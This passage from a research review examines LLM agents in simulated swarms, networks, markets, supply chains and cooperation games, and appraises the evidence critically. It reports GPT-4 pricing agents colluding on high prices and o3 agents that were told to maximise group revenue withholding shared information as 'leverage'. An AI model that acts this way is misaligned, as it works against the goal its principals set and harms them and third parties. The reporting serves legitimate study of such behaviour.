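Large groups had trouble reaching consensus in this experiment, but in the naming game a larger population mostly made the outcome more certain. The likely reason is that a naming-game agent sees five past meetings whether the population has 24 members or 100,000, while an agent in this experiment has to judge the majority from a list that gets longer as the group grows.

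*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) supports this explanation with a new analysis of the majority force. Its simulated agents recognise a clear majority, such as 75 to 25, at every group size, but have more trouble recognising a narrow one as the list grows. But De Marzo and colleagues found no major loss of accuracy when they asked the models to count opinions in longer lists, and they attribute the decline in β to the social content of the prompt. The two findings are compatible if a model can count when asked to but doesn't count carefully when asked only for an opinion. An easy test would be to give agents the totals instead of the list. If misreading the list causes the decline, β should then stop falling as the group grows.

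Even then, groups could be unanimous only up to a certain size. If β stayed at 3.75, for example, the condition β > (ln N)/2 would fail above about 1,800 agents, though an overwhelming majority in larger groups would still choose the same option.

### Which parts of the law transfer

The form of the majority-force law transfers well within this task. It fits nine of the ten models in the preprint, which come from three companies. The value of β does not transfer from one model to another, or even from one group size to another. In the magnet model, β depends on temperature, not on the number of atoms, so there is no physical reason to expect it to fall as a group grows. Someone who used β from a group of 50 to predict how 500 agents would behave could easily predict a consensus that never forms.

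The formula also treats the two options as interchangeable, which the naming-game results make doubtful for many real words. Models of magnets deal with such a preference by adding a term for an outside field:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm + h) + 1]

Here h is positive if agents lean towards the first option when opinion is evenly split. Researchers would have to measure h separately for each model and pair of options. Testing one agent alone may not be enough, since Llama's preference between "straight" and "gay" reversed once agents had memories of other agents' choices.

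All the language models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before, so the published limits and thresholds are poor estimates for current models. The method of extracting choices is more useful because, if the agents' choices depend on a short, structured history, a developer can measure how a new model responds to each memory in the actual prompt and then simulate the population with little compute.

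## Rule-based simulations of swarms and networks rerun with language models

The naming-game studies replaced a language model with a table of its choices. Other researchers have done the reverse, taking a well-known simulation, keeping its environment, and letting a language model make the decisions that a written rule used to make. The prompt determines what such a rerun can show. If it spells out the original rule, the rerun mainly tests whether the model can follow instructions. When the prompt gives only the situation and the goal, the model has to work out how to behave, so the rerun tests whether the group pattern appears without the rule that first produced it.

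### Ants and birds in NetLogo

Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models*, reran two classic models in NetLogo, a widely used program for agent-based modelling. In the ant model, ants search for food and carry it back to a nest. On the way they drop a chemical called pheromone, and other ants follow the trail. The researchers compared colonies of ten ants that followed the original rule, ten controlled by GPT-4o, and five of each. Each kind of colony had five runs of 1,000 steps. The table gives averages:

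| | Original rule | GPT-4o | Half and half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food collected | about 85 | about 85 | about 95 |
| Steps to find food, nearest patch | 71.5 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Steps to find food, middle patch | 93.7 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| Steps to find food, farthest patch | 123.3 | 92.3 | 61.3 |
| Steps to carry it home, nearest patch | 21.0 | 23.0 | 22.0 |
| Steps to carry it home, middle patch | 30.2 | 32.3 | 29.5 |
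| Steps to carry it home, farthest patch | 38.1 | 39.3 | 38.8 |

Jimenez-Romero and colleagues suggest that mixed colonies may combine the strengths of both kinds of ant. But each kind of colony was run only five times, and the mixed colonies' lead of 10 units is about as large as its standard error. The other two kinds of colony tied, but with so few runs they could still differ by about 20 units.

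The average times to find food are misleading because a few very long searches, including one of 720 steps, raise the averages for the rule-based colonies. By median, ants in those colonies found food sooner than GPT-4o's ants at all three patches: 39 steps against 53, 56 against 60, and 47 against 105.

The bird model is a version of Craig Reynolds's 1987 "Boids". Each bird avoids crowding its neighbours (separation), turns towards their average heading (alignment) and turns towards their average position (cohesion). These three rules are enough to produce flocks. GPT-4o controlled only five of the 30 birds, so the experiment doesn't show whether those five could form a flock without the other 25.

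The mixed flock was slightly less aligned than the original one. In the original flock, a bird had a median of 11.2 neighbors that were close to it without colliding and were heading within 15 degrees of its direction. In the mixed flock, the median was 9.4 for the rule-based birds and 5.4 for GPT-4o's birds, which also collided less and tended to fly at the edges of the flock.

Jimenez-Romero and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was being cautious or represented distances differently. A sample reply in their paper points to another possible cause. A bird on a heading of 138° had one neighbour, almost directly south of it and flying on a heading of 248°. Cohesion means turning towards the neighbour's position, here a heading of about 172°, but GPT-4o used the neighbour's own heading instead. Both directions were clockwise from the bird's heading and the turn was limited to 3°, so the answer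 was still right. If the neighbour had been on the bird's other side, still on a heading of 248°, the mistake would have turned the bird away from it. If GPT-4o made this mistake often, its birds would have matched their neighbours' direction without moving closer to them, which would explain why they stayed at the edges.

### What the prompts had to spell out

The paper calls its ant prompts rule-based and its bird prompts knowledge-driven. In practice, both kinds ended up containing most of the rule.

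The first ant prompt came closest to relying on the model's own knowledge. It mentioned pheromone trails and the scent of the nest but didn't explain how to use them. The ants often failed to follow the scents, sometimes moved away from the stronger one, and never foraged in an organised way as a colony. It took nine versions to fix this. The final prompt told ants to follow the nest scent only when carrying food, to follow the strongest pheromone otherwise, and to move away from the nest and turn at random if they sensed no pheromone. Before the researchers added the word "only", ants without food sometimes went back to the nest.

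Two of the changes moved part of the task from GPT-4o into NetLogo code. Early prompts listed the scent strength on the left, in front and on the right as numbers. Later prompts named only the direction with the strongest scent, so NetLogo made the comparison. NetLogo also chose the direction when GPT-4o answered "random".

The prompts for the simulated birds listed separation, alignment and cohesion from the start, with a maximum turn for each. But stable flocks formed only after the researchers specified compass headings, asked the model to explain its answer before giving it, and told it to turn in the shorter direction when aligning.

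These results show that GPT-4o can follow a local rule stated in words well enough to produce the familiar pattern, at least for ants. They are weak evidence that the pattern appears without the rule, since the version that left the most to the model failed. The researchers also kept revising the prompts until the behaviour resembled the original model's, so the resemblance comes partly from that tuning. Newer models may need less help, and rerunning the first ant prompt with one of them would be an easy way to check.

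### Swarm tasks without a written rule

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, gave agents a goal and the physics of their world, but no rule for reaching the goal. Their benchmark, SwarmBench, has five tasks on a grid:

- *Pursuit.* Agents surround a faster prey on all four sides.
- *Synchronization.* All agents switch their lights to the same state, then all to the opposite state, and so on.
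- *Foraging.* Agents carry food from a source to a nest.
- *Flocking.* Agents arrange themselves into a given shape.
- *Transport.* At least five agents push a block out of an exit and then leave through it.

Each agent saw only the 5 × 5 cells around it and remembered the last five rounds. It could send a short anonymous message to the agents within its view. These are the average scores of six of the 13 models over five runs of 100 rounds, with each task scored in its own units:

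| Model | Pursuit | Synchronization | Foraging | Flocking | Transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 9.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 7.1 | 0 |

No other model scored above zero on Transport. The standard deviations for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are exactly twice their averages, so each model succeeded in only one of its five runs.

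The results include no rule-based swarms, so they don't directly measure how far LLM agents fall short of them. In Synchronization, though, if every agent followed a written rule to turn its light on in even rounds and off in odd rounds, the group would score in nearly all of the 100 rounds. The best model averaged 12.6. The opposite rule would work equally well, so the agents needed a shared convention, as in Cat & Dog, but here they could send messages to agree on one.

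Messages clearly affected what the agents did. On several tasks, an agent's next action was easier to predict from the messages it had received than from what it could see. Ruan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the content of messages had little to do with a group's success, which depended more on how the agents moved. That is too sweeping, because in their own analysis the best predictor of success in Pursuit was the share of digits in the messages, which may reflect agents sharing coordinates. In Synchronization it was the length of the messages. All of these findings are correlations, and comparing runs with and without messages, as the ALEM study did, is a better test.

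A sample from Transport shows how a message can influence actions without helping the group. Several agents had gathered directly below the block and were announcing that they would push it left. One message said that the five-agent push was confirmed. The plan was impossible because the rules let agents push a block left only from its right side. The agent whose reply appears in the paper repeated the plan to the others.

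Enlarging each agent's view from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 cells generally improved scores, but going to 7 × 7 added little and slightly lowered scores in Transport. An ideal team could ignore the extra cells, so unless the drop is due to chance, the agents used the information badly. Larger groups did better in Transport, where more agents can push, and worse in Foraging, where they probably got in each other's way.

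All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scores are a poor guide to what current models would achieve.

### A language model at three decision points

A designer can also keep most of a rule-based controller and use the language model only for some decisions. Li, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Foraging*, did this with an established ant-inspired algorithm for robots that collect objects and bring them to a central zone. The ordinary code still handled movement, sensing and virtual pheromone trails. Each simulated robot consulted GPT-5 mini on three occasions:

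- after delivering an object, to decide whether to return to the same place, follow a pheromone trail or search somewhere new;
- after coming back with nothing, to choose among the same three options;
- after 60 seconds of fruitless searching, and every 30 seconds from then on, to decide whether to give up.

The original algorithm makes these decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on tuned parameters. Li and colleagues tuned it for six robots in an 8 × 8 metre arena, with objects in clusters of very unequal size. They compared the two controllers in 36 setups that varied the number of robots, the arena and the layout of the objects. The language-model version collected more in 33 of them, and 70% more on average. It collected 142% more when the objects lay in four equal clusters, but 19% more when they were scattered at random.

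Li and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the baseline's tuning for a single setup. That can't be the full explanation, because the language model also won in the setup for which the baseline had been tuned. The baseline won in only three setups, all with objects scattered at random in the largest arena. But the language model could also send a robot that came back with nothing to the last place where it had found an object, which the original algorithm can't do, and it decided differently when to give up. A fairer baseline would have the same options and a simple written rule for choosing among them, such as "go back if there were several objects there". Without that comparison, the experiment shows that the rest of the algorithm still works when a language model makes these decisions, but not that the model's judgement caused the improvement.

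Because the robots used the model so rarely, they made only about 148 calls per run, or roughly one per robot per minute. Ten ants that consult GPT-4o at every step need 10,000 calls in a run of 1,000 steps. Calls took 6.6 seconds on average, which would be far too slow for steering a robot but is tolerable for choosing where to search next.

### Do sparse networks search better?

Reruns are particularly interesting when simulations and experiments with people disagree, as they do about groups whose members search for good solutions while watching what their neighbours find. A well-connected group spreads a good solution quickly, but everyone may settle on it before anyone finds a better one. Lazer and Friedman used simulations in 2007 to argue that less connected networks can therefore do better on complex problems. Mason and Watts found in a 2012 experiment with people that more connected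 networks did better. Barkoczi and Galesic showed in 2016 that which kind of network does better depends on how the agents learn from each other.

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, repeated the Mason–Watts experiment with a language model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Sixteen agents searched a map of 101 × 101 cells for high payoffs over 15 rounds. Each agent saw the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours. Path length (the average number of links between two agents) ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 across the eight networks.

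Without further instructions, agents chose the exact centre of the map first in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so the group learned the value of one cell instead of 16. A second version added one sentence instructing agents to make their first choice at random, which raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100. The choice of network changed the payoff by less than 3 points.

The researchers also ran two kinds of simulated agent on the same maps. These used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of the whole map from the observed payoffs and uses it to choose the next cell. The table shows how the average payoff changed for each additional link of path length, with standard errors, and how often agents chose a cell within three units of a neighbour's previous choice:

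| Agents | Effect of one extra link | Copied a neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM, default prompt | −0.41 ± 0.82 | 77% |
| LLM, random first choice | −1.37 ± 0.46 | 86% |
| Bayesian, expected improvement | −1.26 ± 0.45 | 75% |
| Bayesian, upper confidence bound | −0.99 ± 0.44 | 74% |
| People in the original experiment | −4.65 ± 1.79 | 54% |

People played on different maps, so only the direction of their result is comparable. When the first choice was random, shorter paths led to higher payoffs for the LLM agents, as in Mason and Watts. Longer paths showed no sign of becoming an advantage on more complex maps. The default agents showed no clear effect, but their estimate is too imprecise to establish that they respond differently to the network.

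The results for the simulated agents also agree with Mason and Watts. Simulations therefore disagree with one another, which fits Barkoczi and Galesic's conclusion that the learning rule matters. Mason and Watts attributed their result to people copying each other only partly and inexactly, which keeps the group diverse. That explanation fits the LLM agents less well, because they copied more than people did and their choices ended up much closer together. By the last round, those choices were two or three cells apart on average, compared with ten for people.

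The scoring may favour short paths, because He and colleagues averaged payoffs over all 15 rounds, which rewards a group for finding a good cell early even if it never finds the best one. Lazer and Friedman's argument is more about how good a solution the group eventually reaches. Path length made no clear difference to last-round payoffs for any of the LLM or simulated agents. The test therefore doesn't support the case for sparse networks, but it isn't strong evidence against it.

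LLM agents were also poor at deciding whom to copy. The correlation between copying and payoff was 0.87 to 0.90 for the Bayesian agents, 0.69 for people, 0.42 for LLM agents with a random first choice, and 0.25 for LLM agents with the default prompt. The Bayesian groups found a cell worth at least 99 points in 91–99% of games. The default LLM groups did so in 25–54%, depending on map complexity, and those with a random first choice in 62–76%. The study used one model and one prompt template, so other models may start and copy differently.

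### One rule, many sentences

In a conventional simulation, a rule such as "move if fewer than 30% of your neighbours are like you" has one meaning. An LLM agent has to interpret the rule, and two sentences that mean the same to a researcher can lead to different behaviour. Liu, Shang and colleagues therefore argue in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) that researchers should test each rule in many wordings.

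Reducing the uncertainty due to wording takes more wordings, not more runs of the same one. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a rule's effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 6 points. The uncertainty due to wording is this figure divided by the square root of the number of wordings, so it is 6 points with one wording, 3 with four and about 1.2 with 26. A thousand runs of one wording would estimate the effect for that wording very precisely but leave the 6 points unchanged.

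The RePair method compares runs with and without an added rule, using the same model, background text and starting conditions, then repeats the comparison with other models and wordings. One of the simulated worlds is a block of 32 homes in mid-century America, loosely based on Schelling's work on segregation. Without an added rule, the rate at which white households left was 2.4 percentage points higher per half-year than the rate for Black households. Adding "Your family would rather not live beside families unlike yourselves", or a rewording of it, increased the gap to 6.8 points. Adding instead a wish for children to grow up among different kinds of people reduced the gap to 0.7 points. Both changes were in the direction the researchers had predicted from the literature.

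Across four worlds, only 12 of the 23 rules had a clear effect in the predicted direction. In a game where players decide how much to contribute to a shared project, some wordings of a dislike of inequality moved the outcome one way and others the opposite way. Both effects make sense, since someone who dislikes inequality might contribute more to avoid getting ahead of the others or less to avoid falling behind. Moving a sentence to another place in the agent's profile could also change its effect.

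The format in which agents make a decision can affect the result as much as the rule does. When households could choose as many actions as they liked, they mostly chatted and did chores, and a household decided to move in only one of six test runs. When they had to choose exactly one action, households moved in all six. A researcher who used only the first format might have concluded that Schelling's result doesn't transfer, when the reason was that almost no households were moving.

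A rerun can also produce the expected outcome for the wrong reason. In a simulation meant to test whether cooperation spreads from person to person, some rules changed contributions in the first round, before the agents had seen what anyone else did, so that part of the effect can't have been contagion. Liu and colleagues recommend checking the record of individual actions as well as the group outcome.

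By these standards, the NetLogo results are less certain than their error bars suggest. The five runs per condition varied the starting conditions but used one final prompt for the ants and one for the birds. Changing a single word in an earlier version of the ant prompt changed the colony's behaviour, which suggests that other wordings could have given noticeably different results.

### Knowing an effect and reproducing it

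When a prompt leaves the rule to the model, the simulation relies on the model's behavior matching its knowledge. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bias Cascade* with 30 experiments based on classic studies of people. Each experiment changed one social factor, such as a penalty or who could see what. A model first predicted the direction of the effect. Then LLM agents acted out the experiment with and without the change, and the researchers compared the direction of the simulated effect with the finding in people.

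The best net directional score was 0.847 for prediction and 0.453 for simulation. Judging by its name, the score is probably the share of effects with the right direction minus the share with the wrong one. If so, and if every effect went one way or the other, the scores would correspond to about 92% and 73% correct, and guessing would score 0. The gap shows that a model can predict what usually happens in a situation without its agents reproducing it, much as GPT-4o could state the principles of flocking before its simulated birds flocked. Because the scores are measured against human behaviour, a low score doesn't show that a simulation result fails to transfer.

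Scores were also worse for experiments with longer chains of cause and effect. Zheng and colleagues explain this as a *bias cascade*, in which small differences in individual behaviour build up as agents respond to each other. The association fits this account but doesn't prove it, because experiments with longer chains may be harder for other reasons.

Language models can choose each option exactly as often as people do and still produce the opposite group effect. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again and try to match each other. The first always repeats its choice. If the second can't see that choice, it repeats its own, and they match half the time. If the second can see it, a person copies it, so the pair always matches. Suppose a model instead always picks the opposite, so the pair never matches. Showing the choice then raises the success rate by 50 percentage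 points for people and lowers it by 50 for models, even though each agent still chooses 1 exactly half the time in every round and condition.

The same argument applies when a language model replaces a written rule. Even if an LLM ant turns left as often as a rule-based ant, a colony of LLM ants may not forage in the same way as a rule-based colony. To find out, a researcher would have to compare how ants of each kind respond to one another's trails, or simulate the whole colony.

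## Simulated markets, supply chains and repeated games

Agents that share one reward only have to work out what is good for the team. When each agent has its own payoff, a group can understand its situation perfectly and still reach a result that harms most of its members, or everyone outside it. Simulations of these settings give each agent a known payoff to maximise, but an LLM agent has only an instruction, such as to maximise profit, which it may follow loosely.

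### How simple algorithms came to charge high prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and set their prices at the same time, period after period. A unit costs 1 to make. In a market of 100 potential customers, their demand formula gives roughly these profits per period:

| Prices | Firm A earns | Firm B earns |
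| --- | --- | --- |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

When both firms charge 1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. A firm that undercuts its rival at 1.92 gains about 7 once, but then loses about 11 in a single period of competitive prices. High prices can therefore last if each firm expects a price cut to start a price war.

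Both firms used Q-learning, a simple reinforcement-learning method. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each price it could charge, given the two prices in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After charging price a in situation s and earning profit π, the algorithm updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

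Here α is the learning rate, δ is the weight on future profits, and the maximum is over the prices a′ available in the next situation, s′. The algorithm starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to those with the highest estimates.

The algorithms could not communicate and were not told to collude. Yet across a wide range of learning settings, their profits were 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, or about 30 to 33 per firm in the table's units. With settings in the middle of the range, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle.

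Calvano and colleagues point out that high prices alone don't prove collusion, because an algorithm may have failed to find a better price. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, algorithms without memory, which can't punish anyone, restricted output more than those with memory. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained algorithm to cut its price. Its rival responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then gradually returned to their old level. They interpret this as a punishment that makes price cuts unprofitable. Profits also fell towards the competitive level when the algorithms gave less weight to the future, as the theory of price wars predicts, although profits rose slightly again at very low weights.

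*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) replicates the drop and return in prices but finds no punishment mechanism in any of five tests, including a cross-play test with learning switched off. The paper concludes that prices would return to the old level after any disturbance, whoever caused it. The algorithms could have learned to punish, since hand-written punishment rules fit into the same table.

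The answer may depend on the learning method. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer method, soft actor-critic, which can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. Learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 36% of his simulations. The simulations therefore show prices rising but support different explanations, so it is hard to define what it would mean for the mechanism to transfer to LLM agents.

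### Language models in the same market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its prompt contained the goal of maximizing long-run profit, but not the demand formula, the fact that the rival was also a computer program, or any suggestion to avoid competition.

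Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher with the profitability version, sometimes above the monopoly price, and combined profits were close to a monopolist's. In a 2026 revision, they report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, for unequal firms and for markets that mix different kinds of pricing agent.

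The outcome therefore transfers well to LLM agents, which reach it thousands of times faster than Q-learning agents. Their prices also depend on how an instruction is worded, which has no counterpart in Q-learning.

Evidence about the mechanism is weaker. Fish and colleagues restarted their runs at early points and replaced an agent's notes with one of three sentences about avoiding price wars. Prices rose substantially, so an agent's notes do affect the prices it sets. But all three sentences also advised against steep price cuts or constant undercutting, and an agent that followed this advice would charge more even if it didn't fear retaliation. In the original runs, only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, though nearly all of these were about avoiding one.

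Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, and that this response faded over several periods. It was stronger with the prompt that led to higher prices. The agents could have been punishing the rival or simply matching its price, since both would produce a similar pattern. The dispute over Q-learning stems from the same ambiguity. Since the researchers can restart a run at any point, they could force one agent to cut its price and check whether the cut was profitable.

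*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues in which LLM firms divided markets among themselves without communicating. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting. With the profits above, even the threat of permanent competition deters a price cut only if δ is at least about 0.4, so one very impatient firm would be enough to break the arrangement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that damages, unlike a fixed fine, grow with the size and duration of an overcharge.

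### Why orders swing more further from the customer

In a supply chain, small changes in what customers buy can cause large swings in what factories produce. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a shop sells 100 crates a week and keeps two weeks' sales in stock. One week it sells 110. If it expects this to continue, it has to replace 110 crates and add 20 to its stock, so it orders 130. Its wholesaler follows the same rule but sees orders jump from 100 to 130. It replaces 130 crates, adds 60 to its stock and orders 190. The increase triples at each step:

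| Firm | Order if it sees only its own customer's orders | Order if it knows the shop's sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shop | 130 | 130 |
| Wholesaler | 190 | 150 |
| Distributor | 370 | 170 |
| Manufacturer | 910 | 190 |

Researchers call this the *bullwhip effect*. Sharing information reduces it because firms no longer mistake a one-off stock adjustment for lasting demand. Delivery delays can make it worse. A firm that is 40 crates short and orders 40 every week until the first delivery arrives, three weeks later, ends up with 80 crates too many.

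Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, had LLM agents play the Beer Game, a standard exercise with these four positions and delivery delays. Each condition had 32 replications of 20 periods. The table gives the median variance of orders, with results from two experiments with people for comparison:

| Players | Without shared information | With shared information |
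| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, first experiment | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, second experiment | 30.9 | 19.8 |

Shared information reduced the swings for all four models. The theorem about extra information in teams didn't apply, because each firm tried to minimise its own costs. For DeepSeek, switching to a reasoning model made about as much difference as sharing information, and for GPT it made far more. People's medians were similar to the LLMs', but their averages were much higher. Without shared information, people's average variances were 8,434 and 1,148, probably because a few groups placed enormous orders, whereas no LLM average was above 60.

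The agents also gave too little weight to goods they had already ordered, as people do, which suggests that part of the mechanism transfers as well as the outcome. The statistical test somewhat overstates the certainty because it treats the 128 firms as independent, although they were grouped into 32 chains of four. The published figures don't show how order variance changes along the chain, so they are stronger evidence for the benefit of sharing information than for the bullwhip effect.

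In a simulated supply chain with four agents, replacing one upstream DeepSeek-V3 agent with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lowered that agent's own costs but raised the chain's total costs when the firms shared no information. Total costs were lowest when all four agents were reasoning models and shared information.

A companion paper, *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), tested information sharing between just two neighbouring firms and reports benefits comparable to full sharing. Under all five information arrangements, orders varied least with DeepSeek-V3.1, more with Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) and most with Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Replacing two of the four Llama agents with a stronger model brought the variance close to that of an all-Qwen chain. It is therefore safer to generalise the finding that sharing helps than any figure for how much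 orders vary.

### Similar totals from different decisions

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players both do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to defect. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which people played this game with their neighbours in a network. Two cooperators earned 7 each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing.

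Theory predicted more cooperation on uneven networks, where some players have many more neighbours than others. In the original experiment, people cooperated about equally on an even grid and an uneven network. Llama 4 agents also showed little difference when their neighbours stayed the same, so this prediction failed for both. Their cooperation, like people's, fell early and then levelled off. The table gives the average share of cooperative choices, with the standard deviation between individuals:

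| Network | People | Llama 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even grid | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Uneven network | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Even grid, neighbours reshuffled | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Uneven network, neighbours reshuffled | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

The totals are similar but not equal, and the similarity partly reflects how the model was chosen. The researchers tested nine models and picked Llama 4 because its cooperation on the grid came closest to people's. Other models cooperated far more or far less.

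Individual decisions matched much less well. On the grid, for the same share of cooperating neighbours, the probability that an agent would cooperate again after cooperating differed from the human figure by an average of 39 percentage points. After a defection, the share of cooperating neighbours affected agents in the opposite direction from people. Agents also differed less from each other than people did. Replacing a fifth of them with agents that chose at random brought some results closer to the human ones but did not make the decision rules match.

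A matched total is weak evidence of a matched mechanism because many different rules produce the same total. Suppose each agent cooperates with probability a + bx, where x is the share of its neighbours who cooperated in the last round. In a well-mixed group, cooperation settles where x = a + bx, so

x = a / (1 − b)

Agents that ignore their neighbours (a = 0.3, b = 0) and agents that respond to them strongly (a = 0.15, b = 0.5) both reach 30% cooperation. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that always cooperate raises total cooperation to 44% in the first group and 53% in the second. The original total alone is therefore not enough to predict the effect of the replacement.

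### Withholding help that costs nothing

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires giving up a possible gain. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation without that sacrifice. Ten copies of a model each worked on two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information that other agents often held. A public directory listed who had each piece. Sending a piece cost nothing, the sender kept its copy, and all agents were prompted to maximise the group's total revenue.

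The experiment includes a coded baseline. Agents that followed a simple rule (ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, submit finished tasks) completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues then automated either the requests or the replies, to find out which part of the work was going wrong. These are the scores as percentages of the coded agents' score:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
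| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

GPT-4.1-mini's problem was mostly competence, since it did badly even when it automatically received everything it asked for. OpenAI's o3 was capable but unhelpful. It did nearly as well as the coded agents when it didn't have to decide whether to reply. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes.

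Yadav and colleagues also attribute o3-mini's result to withholding, but this explanation is less convincing. The o3-mini agents answered 95% of the requests they received when they made the requests themselves, and their score fell by two thirds when the software made the requests instead. The software sent requests to every agent that held a missing piece, so the agents may have struggled with the number of messages.

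A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the score of the coded rule. Giving agents that rule in words also helped every model, but the best reached only about 82% of the coded score. The agents did not reliably carry out a procedure that had been described to them, as with the pseudocode for colouring networks.

The designer of a simulated agent chooses whether it maximises its own revenue or the group's. Here, an agent that maximised only its own revenue would be indifferent to sending information, and one that maximised the group's would always send it. The o3 agents were told to maximise the group's revenue but often bargained as if information were scarce. A theorem about agents with a shared reward may therefore not hold for LLM agents that are only prompted to pursue one.

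The paper's data don't establish that more capable models cooperate less, although its title suggests they do. The correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16 across eight models, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### A town where prices barely moved

In textbook economics, firms respond to a surge in demand by raising prices, and they raise wages as they compete for workers. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) looked for this adjustment in a simulated town based on a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. One hundred LLM agents worked, shopped and ran businesses there. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks and used a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters.

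The main comparison was between runs with few tourists and runs with 12 times as many. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high with more tourists, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each earned about three times as much. Total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices in both cases.

Agents also kept most of the money given directly to them. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 97% of it at the end of the run. By two estimates, the agents spent 3–4% of the money, whereas human households typically spend 20–50%.

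The owners may have considered the demand and decided to leave prices alone, but more likely they rarely considered prices at all. Agents could choose from 19 kinds of action, and only about 18 of the roughly 28,000 actions in each run set a price. The pricing agents in Calvano's market, by contrast, had to set a price every period. The format of the decision mattered in the same way in the rerun of Schelling's model.

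Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the town's design made prices sticky to begin with. Two weeks is also a short time to expect new menus or pay rises, even from people. Agents' wealth ranks barely changed in two weeks, with a correlation of 0.96 between starting and final ranks. The correlation fell to 0.83 in four 12-week runs and 0.75 in the only 26-week run.

Replacing Qwen with the smaller gpt-oss-20b changed every measured outcome, and median wealth fell 23%. Some of this may be due to mistakes in carrying out actions, since the rate of failed economic actions roughly doubled. Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on the economy, but six pairs of runs may be too few to detect a moderate effect.

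In *ABIDES-Economist* (2024), a firm trained by reinforcement learning cut its prices and raised wages to clear its stock after its production suddenly rose. But that was a shock to supply rather than demand, in an economy with two firms and a ten-year horizon, so the contrast with the town doesn't show whether the kind of agent made the difference. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding the town's owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but have not yet tested this.

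## Evidence from working multi-agent systems

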